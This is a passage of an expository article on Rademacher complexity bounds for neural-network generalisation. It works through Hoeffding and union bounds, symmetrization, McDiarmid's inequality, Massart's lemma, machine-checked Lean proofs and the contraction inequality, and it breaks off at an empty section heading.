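# Rademacher complexity bounds on the generalisation of neural networks

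## What does a uniform generalisation bound promise?

Rademacher complexity bounds are theorems of statistical learning theory that limit how much worse a trained model can do on new examples than on its training examples. The approach dates to the 1960s, when Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis began to bound this difference for every model in a class at once, so that the result covers whichever model training produces. Rademacher complexity measures how rich the class is by how closely its functions can match random signs. Neural networks are a hard case for these bounds because they form very rich classes yet often predict well.

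### The learning problem

A supervised learner receives n examples (x_1, y_1), …, (x_n, y_n). Each x_i is an input, say the pixels of a photograph written out as a vector, and y_i is its label, say "cat". Learning theorists assume that the examples are i.i.d., meaning that they are drawn independently from one fixed probability distribution. The learner does not know this distribution, and new examples will come from it too. Bach (2020), in *Learning theory from first principles*, remarks that this assumption never holds in practice, but the bounds still depend on it. They do not apply, for example, when a hospital trains a model on one population of patients and uses it on another.

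A model is a function f with adjustable parameters, and a loss ℓ(f(x), y) scores each of its predictions. Here the loss always lies between 0 and 1. The simplest choice is the 0–1 loss, which is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. The population loss L(f) is the expected loss on a fresh example, and the empirical loss L_n(f) is the average over the sample:

L_n(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i).

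The generalisation gap is L(f) − L_n(f). Training lowers L_n, but the user cares about L, which nobody can compute without knowing the distribution. L can be much larger than L_n. Sutherland (2025), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, fits polynomials of increasing degree to a few noisy points from a cubic curve. The cubic fit has a squared error of 0.23 on the training points and 0.34 on test points. At degree 14, the training error is 0.00 and the test error is about 778,000.

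### One function, fixed in advance

Suppose someone chooses f before anyone has seen the sample. Its losses on the n examples are then independent numbers in [0, 1], each with mean L(f), and their average should settle near that mean. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 makes this exact. For every t > 0,

P( L(f) − L_n(f) > t ) ≤ exp(−2nt²).

The proof applies Markov's inequality to the exponential of λn(L(f) − L_n(f)) for any λ > 0. This bounds the probability that L(f) − L_n(f) is at least t by exp(−λnt) times the expected value of that exponential. Because the examples are independent, the expected value is a product of n factors, one for each example. Hoeffding's lemma bounds each factor by exp(λ²/8) when the loss has a range of length 1. The resulting bound, exp(−λnt + nλ²/8), is smallest at λ = 4t, where it equals exp(−2nt²).

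Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t turns this into a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ,

L(f) ≤ L_n(f) + √( log(1/δ) / (2n) ),

where log is the natural logarithm. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 the extra term is 0.0122. A classifier that errs on 10% of such a sample therefore errs on at most about 11.2% of the population, unless the sample was one of the unlucky 5%.

Training breaks the premise because it chooses f after seeing the data. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives a small example. The inputs are uniformly distributed over a region of the plane, and the true label is 1 on half of its area and 0 on the other half. The model returns the stored label for any input in the training sample and 0 for any other input. Its empirical loss is always 0, but its population loss is 1/2, because a fresh input almost surely matches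 no stored point, so the model returns 0 and is wrong whenever the true label is 1. For a fixed f and n = 10,000, Hoeffding's inequality would bound the probability of a gap this large by exp(−5,000), but this model has that gap for every sample.

The proof requires the losses to be independent draws with mean L(f). The memorising model depends on the points used to evaluate it, so its losses on them are zero by construction and carry no information about L(f). If we fix this model and draw a second sample, Hoeffding's inequality applies again, and the average loss on the new points is close to 1/2 with high probability.

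### A guarantee for every function at once

The standard remedy is to fix a class F of functions before seeing the data and to control the worst gap in it,

sup over f in F of ( L(f) − L_n(f) ),

where the supremum (sup) is the largest value, or the smallest ceiling if no largest value exists. A uniform bound is a number ε that this supremum stays below with probability at least 1 − δ. The probability refers to the draw of the sample. On a good sample the inequality L(f) ≤ L_n(f) + ε holds for all of F simultaneously, so the learner may pick any member by any procedure, stop training whenever it likes, and still rely on it.

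A uniform generalisation bound is informative only if the function class excludes some functions. *Generalization Theory and Rademacher Complexity* (Daskalakis, Shady and colleagues, 2018) considers the class of all functions from [0, 1] to [0, 1] and gives one that takes one value on the sample points and another everywhere else. Its sample average differs from its expectation by 1, the largest possible gap, however large the sample is.

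If F contains only N functions, Hoeffding's inequality is nearly enough. For each f the probability of a gap above ε is at most exp(−2nε²). The union bound, which holds for any events whether or not they are independent, limits the probability that at least one of them occurs to the sum of their probabilities. Some function in F therefore has a gap above ε with probability at most N exp(−2nε²). Set this equal to δ, and with probability at least 1 − δ every f in F satisfies

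L(f) ≤ L_n(f) + √( log(N/δ) / (2n) ).

With N = 1,000, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the extra term is 0.0223, against 0.0122 for a single function, so allowing any choice among the thousand functions adds about one percentage point. The 0.0223 is not far above the gap that selection can actually produce. If a thousand classifiers each label inputs by independent coin flips, they all have population loss 1/2. Their empirical losses scatter around 1/2 with a standard deviation of 0.005, and the lowest is typically about 0.016 below 1/2.

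The same arithmetic applies to test sets. A test set gives the single-function guarantee for one finished model, which is why Bach says that, formally, one can use it only once. Someone who scores a thousand finished models on the same 10,000 test examples and keeps the best one should expect only the thousand-function guarantee.

A uniform bound also limits how far training can fall short of the best function in the class. Let f be the function with the smallest empirical loss and g the one with the smallest population loss. Since L_n(f) ≤ L_n(g),

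L(f) − L(g) ≤ ( L(f) − L_n(f) ) + ( L_n(g) − L(g) ).

The uniform bound controls the first bracket, and Hoeffding's inequality controls the second, because g does not depend on the sample. Sutherland (2025), in *ERM with finite hypothesis classes*, combines them into a total bound of √( 2 log((N+1)/δ) / n ), which is 0.045 for the numbers above. This bound does not cover how well g itself performs, which depends on the choice of class.

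### Counting the functions in a network

A feedforward network of depth D computes

f(x) = W_D σ( W_{D−1} σ( … σ(W_1 x) … ) ).

The W_j are matrices of weights, the parameters that training adjusts. The activation function σ acts on each coordinate separately and is usually the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, σ(a) = max(0, a), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. The width m is the number of neurons in a hidden layer, which is the number of coordinates in the output of a W_j other than the last. The formula omits additive offsets because a constant extra coordinate in the input can replace them.

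A computer stores each weight in finitely many bits, so every network class in practical use is finite. With p weights of 32 bits each it has at most 2^(32p) members, and the finite-class bound applies. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 it gives:

| Class | Number of functions | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed function | 1 | 0.012 |
| A list | 1,000 | 0.022 |
| A longer list | 1,000,000 | 0.029 |
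| Networks with 100 weights | 2^3,200 | 0.33 |
| Networks with 902 weights | 2^28,864 | 1.00 |

A bound of 1 is vacuous for a loss that never exceeds 1, because it rules nothing out. At 32 bits per weight, the bound drops below 1 only with more than about 11 examples per weight. Sutherland works out the case of a 100-megabyte image network. The bound requires about 28 billion examples to guarantee, with a probability of only one half, that training comes within 0.2 of the best such network.

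The union bound is wasteful partly because it treats functions as unrelated. Two networks that differ by 0.00001 in one weight count as two separate functions, although they make almost the same errors. The VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension avoids this by counting labellings. It is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) proved in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* that, for ReLU networks with p weights and depth D, it can reach order pD log p but no more. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) explain in *Deep learning* that the worst gap for the least favourable distribution is of order √(VC dimension / n), so this bound too becomes vacuous once weights outnumber examples.

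Deep learning often works in exactly that regime, and the trained networks can fit noisy training data almost perfectly and still predict well.

There is a way to rescue the union bound. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls parameter counting a poor proxy for complexity and recommends a weighted version. The proof above allowed each function the same share δ/N of the failure probability. Allow f the share δP(f) instead, where P is any probability distribution over F that one fixes before seeing the data, and the extra term becomes

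√( ( log(1/P(f)) + log(1/δ) ) / (2n) ).

If P favours functions with short descriptions, the complexity term for a network that compresses to C bits is roughly C log 2, however many weights the network has. With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, a network that compresses to 1,000 bytes has a gap of at most 0.24. Wilson cites a bound of this kind by Lotfi and colleagues that limits the error of a model with millions of parameters on the image benchmark CIFAR-10 to 16.6%, with probability at least 95%. So counting can give a useful bound, provided that the trained network compresses well. Wilson calls it "a fascinating open question" why larger networks seem to favour compressible solutions more strongly.

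### The size of the weights

The other way out is to measure how large the weights are and ignore how many there are. In 1996 Peter Bartlett, in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, observed that networks often succeed with far fewer training examples than weights, and proved a bound that allows for this. The bound covers networks of sigmoid units, whose activation is a bounded S-shaped curve, under the condition that the absolute values of the weights entering each neuron sum to at most A. Up to logarithmic factors, the gap then shrinks at the rate

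(cA)^(D(D+1)/2) · √( log d / n ),

where d is the number of input coordinates and c a constant. The number of neurons does not appear. Depth does, and severely: with ten layers the exponent is 55, so that A = 2 would contribute a factor of 2^55 even if c were 1. Bartlett (1998), in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, set the result against the earlier advice that the number of examples should grow at least linearly with the number of parameters.

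Small weights help only if the loss depends on the scale of the output. Halving every weight in a ReLU network of depth D divides the output by 2^D but doesn't change its sign. A class of small-weight networks can therefore produce every labelling that the unrestricted class can, and has the same VC dimension. To make scale matter, Bartlett's theorem counts a training example as an error unless the network classifies it correctly with an output of magnitude at least γ.

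Linear functions show the effect most cleanly, and they are the starting point of *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (2017). If the weight vector has length at most M and the inputs have length at most B, the gap shrinks like MB/√n, whatever the dimension. This holds for losses that are Lipschitz, a condition on how fast a function can change. A function f is ρ-Lipschitz if

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ ρ ‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′,

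so that its output moves at most ρ times as far as its input. ReLU is 1-Lipschitz. The 0–1 loss jumps, and is Lipschitz for no ρ. The condition makes memorising expensive: to give two inputs at distance 0.1 the outputs γ and −γ, a function needs ρ of at least 20γ.

This can be stated in terms of the weights using two matrix norms. The spectral norm ‖W‖_2 is the largest factor by which W stretches a vector, and the Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For example, the matrix W with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) has Frobenius norm √(9 + 16 + 25) = √50 ≈ 7.07. It sends (1, 1) to (3, 9), increasing the length from √2 to √90. This is a factor of √45 ≈ 6.71, the largest in any direction, so it is the spectral norm. W stretches the perpendicular vector (1, −1) by a factor of √5, and the squares of the two factors add up to 50, the square of the Frobenius norm. In general,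 the Frobenius norm combines the stretches in all directions and the spectral norm is only the largest, so the Frobenius norm is always at least as large. For the m-by-m identity matrix, the spectral norm is 1 and the Frobenius norm is √m, which is 32 at a width of 1,024.

Multiplication by W is ‖W‖_2-Lipschitz, ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, and composing functions multiplies their Lipschitz bounds. A ReLU network is therefore Lipschitz with constant at most ‖W_1‖_2 · ‖W_2‖_2 ⋯ ‖W_D‖_2. For ten layers, this bound is 1,024 if every spectral norm is 2, and 1 if every spectral norm is 1.

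## How do random signs measure the gap between training and population loss?

A class of networks with bounded weights contains infinitely many functions, so a union bound over them is useless for bounding the largest gap between training and population loss. Symmetrization bounds the expected value of this gap by a quantity that involves only samples of size n and n random signs, not the unknown population loss L.

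Each example is a pair z_i = (x_i, y_i). The loss class G contains one function g(z) = ℓ(f(x), y) for each model f in F. The population loss of f is the expected value E g(z), and its empirical loss is the average of g(z_1), …, g(z_n).

### Definition and a small example

Rademacher signs ε_1, …, ε_n are independent random variables, each +1 or −1 with probability one half, and independent of the sample. The empirical Rademacher complexity of G on a given sample is

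R̂_n(G) = E_ε [ sup_g (1/n) Σ ε_i g(z_i) ],

where E_ε averages over the signs and leaves the sample fixed. The Rademacher complexity R_n(G) is the average of R̂_n(G) over samples. For each draw of the signs, the supremum selects the function that is largest where the sign is +1 and smallest where it is −1. If the class contains a good match for most sign patterns, its complexity is large. The definition works for any class of real-valued functions, so F has a complexity as well as G.

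Threshold classifiers on the real line are simple enough to work out by hand. The classifier f_t outputs +1 if x ≥ t and −1 otherwise. On two points x_1 < x_2, the possible outputs are (+1, +1), (−1, +1) and (−1, −1). The output (+1, −1) is impossible because any threshold that labels x_1 positive also labels x_2 positive.

| Signs (ε_1, ε_2) | Best available outputs | Value of (1/2) Σ ε_i f(x_i) |
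|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | (+1, +1) | 1 |
| (−1, +1) | (−1, +1) | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| (+1, −1) | (+1, +1) or (−1, −1) | 0 |

The four sign patterns are equally likely, so the empirical complexity is 3/4.

The complexity of the same class can be calculated on n distinct points. With the points sorted, let S_k be the sum of the first k signs. A threshold that puts the first k points on the negative side gives Σ ε_i f(x_i) = S_n − 2S_k. Since S_n averages to zero and the walk S_k is symmetric about zero, the complexity equals 2/n times the expected maximum of a random walk with n steps. That maximum is close to √(2n/π), so the complexity is about 1.6/√n. For n = 10,000 it is 0.0159, even though the class is infinite.

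Some rules follow directly from the definition. A class with a single function has complexity 0 because the signs average to zero. For the same reason, adding one fixed function to every member of a class doesn't change its complexity. Multiplying every function by c multiplies the complexity by |c|. Enlarging a class can't reduce its complexity. Daskalakis and colleagues also prove that adding all weighted averages of the members to the class leaves its complexity unchanged, because Σ ε_i g(z_i) for a weighted average is the weighted average of the members' sums, which can't exceed the largest of them.

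### The symmetrization proof

Let Φ be the largest gap in the class on the sample,

Φ = sup_g ( E g(z) − (1/n) Σ g(z_i) ).

The claim is that E Φ ≤ 2 R_n(G).

Begin by imagining a second sample z′_1, …, z′_n, independent of the first and from the same distribution. Nobody collects it. The lecture notes *Rademacher complexity* call it a ghost sample because it exists only in the proof. The average of g over the ghost sample has expected value E g(z), so

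Φ = sup_g E′ [ (1/n) Σ ( g(z′_i) − g(z_i) ) ],

where E′ averages over the ghost sample and holds the first sample fixed.

Now move the supremum inside the expectation. This can only increase the value, since choosing the best g separately for each ghost sample is at least as good as choosing one g for all of them. Averaging over the first sample too gives

E Φ ≤ E sup_g (1/n) Σ ( g(z′_i) − g(z_i) ).

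The expression no longer contains the population loss, only the largest amount by which any function in the class can do better on one sample than on an equally large test set.

Next come the random swaps. The examples z_i and z′_i have the same distribution and are independent of each other and of all the rest, so exchanging them doesn't alter the joint distribution of the 2n examples. It does turn the i-th term of the sum into its negative. One can therefore put any fixed pattern of plus and minus signs in front of the n terms, and the expected supremum stays the same, even though the supremum for a particular pair of samples may change. If every fixed pattern gives the same expectation, a random pattern gives it too:

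E sup_g (1/n) Σ ( g(z′_i) − g(z_i) ) = E sup_g (1/n) Σ ε_i ( g(z′_i) − g(z_i) ).

Finally, split the sum in two. The supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema, so the right-hand side is at most

E sup_g (1/n) Σ ε_i g(z′_i) + E sup_g (1/n) Σ (−ε_i) g(z_i).

The first term is R_n(G), because the ghost sample has the same distribution as the real one. The second is also R_n(G), because −ε_i has the same distribution as ε_i. The two terms add up to 2R_n(G), which completes the proof.

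### What the proof requires of the data and of the signs

The ghost sample must have the same distribution as the data so that its average estimates the population loss. The swap also requires each example to be independent of all the others. The split uses only the symmetry of the signs.

The inequality holds because the signs are symmetric, and it would still hold if they were not independent of each other. If a single coin flip set all n signs, for example, the "complexity" would be half the difference between the highest and the lowest empirical loss in the class, which does not shrink as n grows. Independent signs make the bound small because they tend to cancel, so for any one function the sum (1/n) Σ ε_i g(z_i) is typically of order 1/√n.

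Dependent data can make the bound false. Suppose the n examples are all copies of a single draw, like one photograph stored 10,000 times. Let G contain a function g that takes the values 0 and 1 with probability one half each, together with 1 − g. Both have population loss 1/2. On the sample, one of them has average 0 and the other has average 1, so the largest gap is always 1/2. The random signs still mostly cancel, so the complexity is about 0.4/√n, or 0.004 for n = 10,000. Twice the complexity is 0.008, far below the true gap of 0.5. The proof fails at the swap, because exchanging one pair would put a different example among the copies, and the original distribution never produces such a sample. Consecutive frames of one video are close to this case.

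In *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) write the whole argument in the proof-checking language Lean and call the i.i.d. assumption essential for symmetrization. A version of the proof still works if the examples are independent but come from n different distributions, provided each ghost example is drawn from the same distribution as its partner. This version bounds the loss averaged over those n distributions, which may differ from the loss on the next example.

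### From the expected gap to a guarantee

Symmetrization limits the average of Φ over samples, but a user has only one sample. Colin McDiarmid's inequality of 1989 closes this gap. Let φ be a function of n independent random variables, and suppose that changing the i-th variable alone never changes φ by more than c_i. Then for every t > 0,

P( φ − E φ ≥ t ) ≤ exp( −2t² / Σ c_i² ).

To prove it, we reveal the variables one at a time and track the expected value of φ given those revealed so far. This expected value starts at E φ and ends at φ. Revealing the i-th variable changes it by an amount that averages zero and, because the variables are independent, lies in an interval of length c_i. Hoeffding's lemma bounds the expected exponential of λ times this change by exp(λ²c_i²/8). Multiplying the n bounds and choosing the best λ gives the result, as in the proof of Hoeffding's inequality, the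 special case where φ is an average.

Replacing one example changes the empirical loss of every function in G by at most 1/n, since losses lie between 0 and 1. The largest gap Φ therefore changes by at most 1/n as well. With c_i = 1/n, McDiarmid's inequality gives P(Φ ≥ E Φ + t) ≤ exp(−2nt²), the same expression that Hoeffding's inequality gives for a single function fixed in advance. Together with symmetrization this yields the main theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F satisfies

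L(f) ≤ L_n(f) + 2 R_n(G) + √( log(1/δ) / (2n) ).

The last term also appears in the single-function guarantee and equals 0.0122 for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. Allowing any function in the class to be chosen adds 2 R_n(G) to the bound.

For classifiers with outputs ±1 and the 0–1 loss, there is a simpler form. The loss equals (1 − y f(x))/2. The constant 1/2 does not affect the complexity, and −y_i ε_i is again a random sign, so R̂_n(G) = ½ R̂_n(F). The factor 2 cancels:

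L(f) ≤ L_n(f) + R_n(F) + √( log(1/δ) / (2n) ).

For threshold classifiers with n = 10,000 and inputs from a continuous distribution, the extra terms sum to 0.0159 + 0.0122 = 0.028. The union bound gave 0.022 for only 1,000 functions.

### A version computable from the sample

R_n(G) still depends on the unknown distribution through the average over samples. The empirical complexity does not, and it too changes by at most 1/n when one example changes. McDiarmid's inequality therefore applies again. In the textbook chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension*, Mohri, Rostamizadeh and Talwalkar give each of the two applications half of the failure probability. With probability at least 1 − δ/2, R_n(G) exceeds R̂_n(G) by at most √(log(2/δ)/(2n)). This excess enters the bound twice, because the complexity has the coefficient 2, and the fluctuation of Φ adds the same amount once more. So, with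 probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F satisfies

L(f) ≤ L_n(f) + 2 R̂_n(G) + 3 √( log(2/δ) / (2n) ).

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.041, up from 0.012. Applying McDiarmid's inequality once, to Φ − 2 R̂_n(G), gives a slightly better bound. Replacing one example changes this difference by at most 3/n, so the last term becomes 3√(log(1/δ)/(2n)), or 0.037. Koltchinskii combines the two quantities in this way in *Rademacher Penalties and Structural Risk Minimization* and credits the improvement to Don Hush and Clint Scovel.

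Symmetrization averages over the data as well as the signs, so it naturally gives the expected complexity R_n(G). *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) points out that the tools for bounding the complexity of particular classes work on any fixed sample. If such a bound holds for every sample, it also holds for R_n(G), and the user can keep the smaller last term.

### Complexity as the ability to fit noise

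Treat the signs as labels. For a classifier with outputs ±1, the product ε_i f(x_i) is 1 if f predicts the label ε_i and −1 if it does not. Hence (1/n) Σ ε_i f(x_i) is 1 minus twice the error rate of f on the labels ε_1, …, ε_n. The supremum over F selects the classifier with the lowest error, so

R̂_n(F) = 1 − 2 E_ε [ lowest error in F on the random labels ].

On the two points above, thresholds fit three of the four labellings perfectly and get one label wrong on the fourth. The average lowest error is 1/8, so the complexity is again 1 − 2 × 1/8 = 3/4. If the best classifier in a class typically errs on 45% of random labels, the complexity is 0.1 and the theorem is useful. If it errs on 20%, the complexity is 0.6.

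A class that fits every labelling of the sample has empirical complexity 1, which makes the bound L(f) ≤ L_n(f) + 1 + … vacuous. The trained classifier may still be good, because the labels may follow a simple rule that training has found. The complexity cannot reflect this, since the formula for R̂_n(F) uses only the inputs x_i from the sample, not their true labels. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) predicts a complexity close to 1 for deep networks because they can fit nearly every labelling, and experiments with random labels test this directly.

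The formula also means one can try to measure the complexity by assigning random labels to the inputs, finding the classifier with the lowest error, and computing 1 minus twice that error. *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* (Bartlett and Mendelson, 2002) shows that a single draw of the labels is enough. In the notation used here, the result differs from R_n(F) by t or more with probability at most 2 exp(−nt²/2), so for n = 10,000 it is within 0.027 with probability 95%.

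They also describe a variant without random labels, the maximum discrepancy, which is the largest difference over the class F between the average loss on one half of the sample and the average loss on the other. As before, it equals 1 minus twice the lowest error that any classifier in F achieves on the altered sample, which here is the whole sample with the true labels flipped in one half. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap of every classifier in F is at most the maximum discrepancy plus 3√(log(1/δ)/(2n)).

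Mohri, Rostamizadeh and Talwalkar note that finding the lowest error on random labels is computationally hard for some function classes, and Koltchinskii notes that in many cases only an approximate solution of unknown accuracy is available. If a training run stops at 30% error on random labels, the lowest error is at most 30%, so the complexity is probably at least about 0.4. But a generalisation bound needs an upper limit on the complexity, which the run doesn't provide. A run that reaches zero error is enough to show that the bound is uninformative, because the complexity is then probably close to its maximum of 1.

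### Counting labellings on the sample

Since exact computation is rarely possible, most applications bound the complexity from above. The simplest such bound uses the fact that only the outputs on the sample matter. Suppose that the classifiers in F produce N different labellings of x_1, …, x_n. Massart's lemma states that

R̂_n(F) ≤ √( 2 log N / n ).

For the proof, let λ > 0 and let M be the largest of the N sums (1/n) Σ ε_i f(x_i). Jensen's inequality for the convex exponential gives exp(λ E_ε M) ≤ E_ε exp(λM). The exponential of the largest sum is at most the sum of all N exponentials, each of which has expected value at most exp(λ²/(2n)) by Hoeffding's lemma applied to each sign. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives E_ε M ≤ (log N)/λ + λ/(2n), and λ = √(2n log N) minimises the right-hand side.

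For a list of 1,000 classifiers and n = 10,000, the lemma gives a complexity of at most 0.037 and a total bound of 0.049, more than twice the 0.022 from the union bound. Using random signs therefore loosens the bound by a constant factor for finite classes. The advantage of random signs is that N is the number of labellings, not the number of functions. The infinitely many thresholds produce only n + 1 labellings of n distinct points, so for n = 10,000 the lemma gives a finite and useful bound of 0.043, though this is 2.7 times the exact value of 0.0159.

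A class with finite VC dimension v produces at most (en/v)^v labellings of n points when n ≥ v, so Massart's lemma recovers the VC guarantee up to a logarithmic factor. Bartlett and Mendelson remark that Rademacher bounds can never be much worse than the VC results and can be considerably better, because they measure the class on the observed data rather than on the worst possible points.

### The converse inequality

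An upper bound invites the suspicion that the proof was careless and that a sharper argument would give a much smaller number. For the class as a whole, this is not so. Write R_n^abs(G) for the complexity with absolute values, the expected value of sup_g |(1/n) Σ ε_i g(z_i)|, which is at least R_n(G). Koltchinskii records the two-sided inequality

½ R_n^abs(G) − 1/(2√n) ≤ E sup_g | E g(z) − (1/n) Σ g(z_i) | ≤ 2 R_n^abs(G).

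The right half is symmetrization with absolute values. The left half runs the same steps backwards. Subtracting its mean E g(z) from each g changes (1/n) Σ ε_i g(z_i) by E g(z) times the average sign. The average sign has expected size at most 1/√n, so the complexity falls by at most 1/√n. Replacing the mean with the value on a ghost example can only increase the expected supremum. The swap argument then removes the signs, leaving the expected largest difference between the averages on two independent samples. By the triangle inequality, this is at most twice the expected largest deviation of one sample's average from the mean. Dividing by 2 gives the left half.

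The term 1/(2√n) is needed because, when G contains only the constant function 1, the empirical and population averages are always equal but R_n^abs(G) is about 0.8/√n.

For a loss class with R_n^abs(G) = 0.2 and n = 10,000, the expected largest deviation lies between 0.095 and 0.4, so the symmetrization bound is at most about four times too large. If a class of ±1 classifiers fits every labelling of almost every sample, its loss class has complexity 1/2, and the expected largest deviation is at least 1/4 − 1/(2√n), or 0.245 at the same n. If the class also contains −f whenever it contains f, some function has a gap of this size with empirical loss below population loss, because negating a classifier reverses the sign of its gap under the 0–1 loss. McDiarmid's inequality keeps the largest deviation near its expectation on most samples, so no proof technique can give a small uniform bound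 for such a class.

The remaining looseness comes from taking a supremum over the class. *Statistical Complexity of Quantum Learning* (2023) notes that the complexity tightly describes the largest deviation in the class, but that the trained model may be far from the function that attains it. One can tighten the guarantee for a trained model by choosing a smaller class that still contains it, or by no longer requiring the bound to hold for every function in the class.

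### History

The ghost sample goes back to Vapnik and Chervonenkis, who compared probabilities, whereas the modern proof compares expectations. *Symmetrization (where we start seeing ghost samples)* gives a version of their argument. Suppose that some function has a gap larger than t on the sample. If nt² ≥ 2, Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often an average strays far from its mean, implies that the function's average loss on the ghost sample is within t/2 of its population loss with probability at least one half. When it is, the average losses on the two samples differ by more than t/2. The probability of a gap above t is therefore at most twice the probability of a difference above t/2, and because both samples are finite, one can count labellings.

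According to Koltchinskii, random signs entered the theory of empirical processes, the study of how sample averages deviate from their means over whole classes of functions, in papers by Koltchinskii (1981), David Pollard (1982) and especially Evarist Giné and Joel Zinn (1984). They simplified the original proofs considerably, and for years they were used only as a device in proofs. In a 2001 paper, Koltchinskii proposed computing the supremum from the data, instead of only bounding it, and using it as a penalty when choosing between classes of different sizes. He argued that VC penalties hold for all distributions at once and are often much too large for the one at hand. In *Rademacher Processes and Bounding the Risk of Function Learning*, Koltchinskii and Panchenko report a comparison by Fernando Lozano in which this penalty outperformed both VC penalties and cross-validation for choosing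 how many intervals a classifier should use.

Bartlett and Mendelson proved general bounds for losses between 0 and 1, and rules that bound the complexity of decision trees, voting methods and neural networks by that of the simpler classes they are built from. Definitions of the complexity differ between papers, which matters when comparing theorems. Theirs has 2/n in place of 1/n and takes absolute values, so their complexity is at least twice the one used here, and their general theorem has no factor of 2 in front of the complexity.

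### Machine-checked proofs

Sonoda and colleagues proved the main theorem in Lean, including symmetrization and McDiarmid's inequality. For functions with |g| ≤ b, their result states that

P( sup_g | E g(z) − (1/n) Σ g(z_i) | ≥ 2 R_n^abs(G) + t ) ≤ exp( −nt² / (2b²) ).

With b = 1, the last term of the bound is twice as large as in the theorem above, because b = 1 allows values between −1 and 1. Subtracting 1/2 from a loss between 0 and 1 leaves all deviations unchanged and allows b = 1/2, which removes the extra factor of 2.

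The supremum of uncountably many random variables need not be a random variable, and when it is not, the probability in the theorem is undefined. Formalising the theorem exposed this problem, which textbooks usually pass over. Mohri, Rostamizadeh and Talwalkar assume in a footnote that it does not arise, and Koltchinskii assumes a countable class. Sonoda and colleagues first prove the theorem for countable classes. They then extend it to parameter spaces that contain a countable dense subset, such as the rational points among all real weight vectors, provided that each function's value on each example varies continuously with the parameters. Networks with a continuous activation and loss meet this condition. The 0–1 loss does not, because it jumps when the weights cross a decision boundary. Even with this loss, the countable version covers networks whose weights are stored in finitely many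 bits, since they form a finite class.

The project took more than two years of mostly manual work, with language models helping on routine steps from mid-2025. In *AI4SLT*, Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) describe a larger Lean library of learning theory, for which people designed the proof strategies and AI agents wrote the formal proofs. They too found implicit assumptions and missing details in standard textbooks.

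## How does contraction remove the loss function?

The main theorem bounds the generalisation gap by the complexity of the loss class G, but limits on a network's weights restrict the class F of models. For classifiers with outputs ±1 and the 0–1 loss, algebra gave R̂_n(G) = ½ R̂_n(F). That algebra no longer works for a network, because its outputs are real numbers and its training loss is usually a curved function of them. The contraction inequality can be used instead, and requires only that the loss be Lipschitz in the model's output.

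### The inequality and its proof

Let φ_1, …, φ_n be ρ-Lipschitz functions from the real numbers to the real numbers. For any class F of real-valued functions and any fixed inputs x_1, …, x_n,

E sup_f Σ ε_i φ_i(f(x_i)) ≤ ρ E sup_f Σ ε_i f(x_i),

where E averages over the signs. Each example may have its own φ_i, which is how the labels enter. Rebeschini (2022), in *Rademacher Complexity. Examples*, sets φ_i(a) = ℓ(a, y_i). Dividing by n then gives

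R̂_n(G) ≤ ρ R̂_n(F),

and neither the loss nor the labels appear on the right except through ρ.

The inequality holds for the average over the signs but can fail for a particular draw. Suppose that n = 1, that the functions in F take the values 0 and 1 at x_1, and that φ_1(a) = −a. When ε_1 = −1, the supremum on the left is 1 and the one on the right is 0, so the inequality fails. When ε_1 = +1, the left is 0 and the right is 1. Both sides average ½.

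Meir and Zhang (2003), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Bayesian Mixture Algorithms*, prove the inequality by removing one φ_i at a time. Hold the signs ε_2, …, ε_n fixed and write S(f) for the sum of the terms ε_i φ_i(f(x_i)) with i ≥ 2. Since ε_1 is +1 or −1 with equal probability, averaging the supremum over ε_1 gives

½ sup_f [ φ_1(f(x_1)) + S(f) ] + ½ sup_f′ [ −φ_1(f′(x_1)) + S(f′) ].

The functions f and f′ vary separately, so this equals a single supremum over pairs:

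½ sup_{f, f′} [ φ_1(f(x_1)) − φ_1(f′(x_1)) + S(f) + S(f′) ].

Now φ_1 appears only in a difference, and the Lipschitz condition bounds that difference by ρ|f(x_1) − f′(x_1)|. The absolute value is harmless. Swapping f and f′ leaves S(f) + S(f′) unchanged and reverses the sign of f(x_1) − f′(x_1), so for every pair with a negative difference there is another pair with the same total and a positive one. The expression is therefore at most

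½ sup_{f, f′} [ ρ f(x_1) − ρ f′(x_1) + S(f) + S(f′) ].

Splitting this supremum into two again gives the average over ε_1 of sup_f [ ε_1 ρ f(x_1) + S(f) ]. This step replaces φ_1 with multiplication by ρ and leaves everything else unchanged. Repeating the step for φ_2, …, φ_n proves the inequality.

Because φ_i enters only through differences, adding a constant to it has no effect. Only the outputs that functions in F actually produce at x_i matter, so φ_i needs to be Lipschitz on that range and may be as steep as it likes elsewhere. The examples need not share a constant either. If φ_i is ρ_i-Lipschitz, Meir and Zhang obtain

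E sup_f Σ ε_i φ_i(f(x_i)) ≤ E sup_f Σ ε_i ρ_i f(x_i).

*Distribution-dependent Generalization Bounds for Tuning Linear Regression Across Tasks* (2025) extends the lemma to losses that are Lipschitz in a function of the output, rather than in the output itself. For example, if the output a satisfies |a| ≤ 1, the loss a⁴ changes by at most twice the change in a², so the complexity of the loss is at most twice that of the squared outputs.

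### Losses that qualify

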